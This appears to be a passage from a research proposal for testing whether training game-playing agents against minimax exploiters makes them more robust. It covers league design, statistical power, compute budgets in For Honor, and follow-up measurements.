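A proper test would give equal computing time to three leagues: one with minimax exploiters, one with exploiters that receive only the game's own reward, and one without exploiters, where the main agent gets all the hardware and plays against itself and its past versions. Time spent choosing α should count towards the minimax league's total, unless the researchers fix α in advance.

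Five runs of each type of league would be enough to detect a large difference. If the type made no difference, the chance that all five main agents from one particular type would be harder to exploit than all five from another would be one in 252. With three runs of each, it would be one in 20.

The researchers would then freeze the 15 final main agents and train six new exploiters against each, three with the minimax reward and three without. None of these exploiters should have taken part in a league. Comparing the two kinds would separate several outcomes:

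- If the minimax league's agents resist both kinds for longer, its exploiters have made them more robust.
- If they resist new minimax exploiters but lose quickly to ordinary ones, the training has probably left blind spots.
- If they win duels against the other main agents but are no harder to exploit, they have become stronger without becoming more robust.

All 90 exploiters need the same time limit, and the report should include those that fail, because leaving them out would make the agents look easier to beat than they are. The researchers should save each exploiter at regular intervals, choose its best version, and measure that version's win rate in new games, so that a lucky streak doesn't inflate the result. If exploiters starting from random weights never win, they could first train against older versions of the main agent, as the Go adversaries did.

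The experiment would be feasible in For Honor. At 24 hours each, the 15 leagues would take 15 machine-days. If one machine can train two exploiters at once, as it trained an exploiter and a main agent together in the league, the 90 exploiters would take another 45. Ten machines could finish in about six days, not counting the main agents' initial training. Tic-Tac-Toe would be a useful trial run because a computer can work out the exact best response and show which weaknesses the trained exploiters missed.

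Two further measurements would take little extra work. Testing the main agents against the game's scripted fighters would show whether the agents had lost ordinary skill. Recording each main agent's value estimate during the games it lost would show whether the exploiters had won from positions where that estimate was high.
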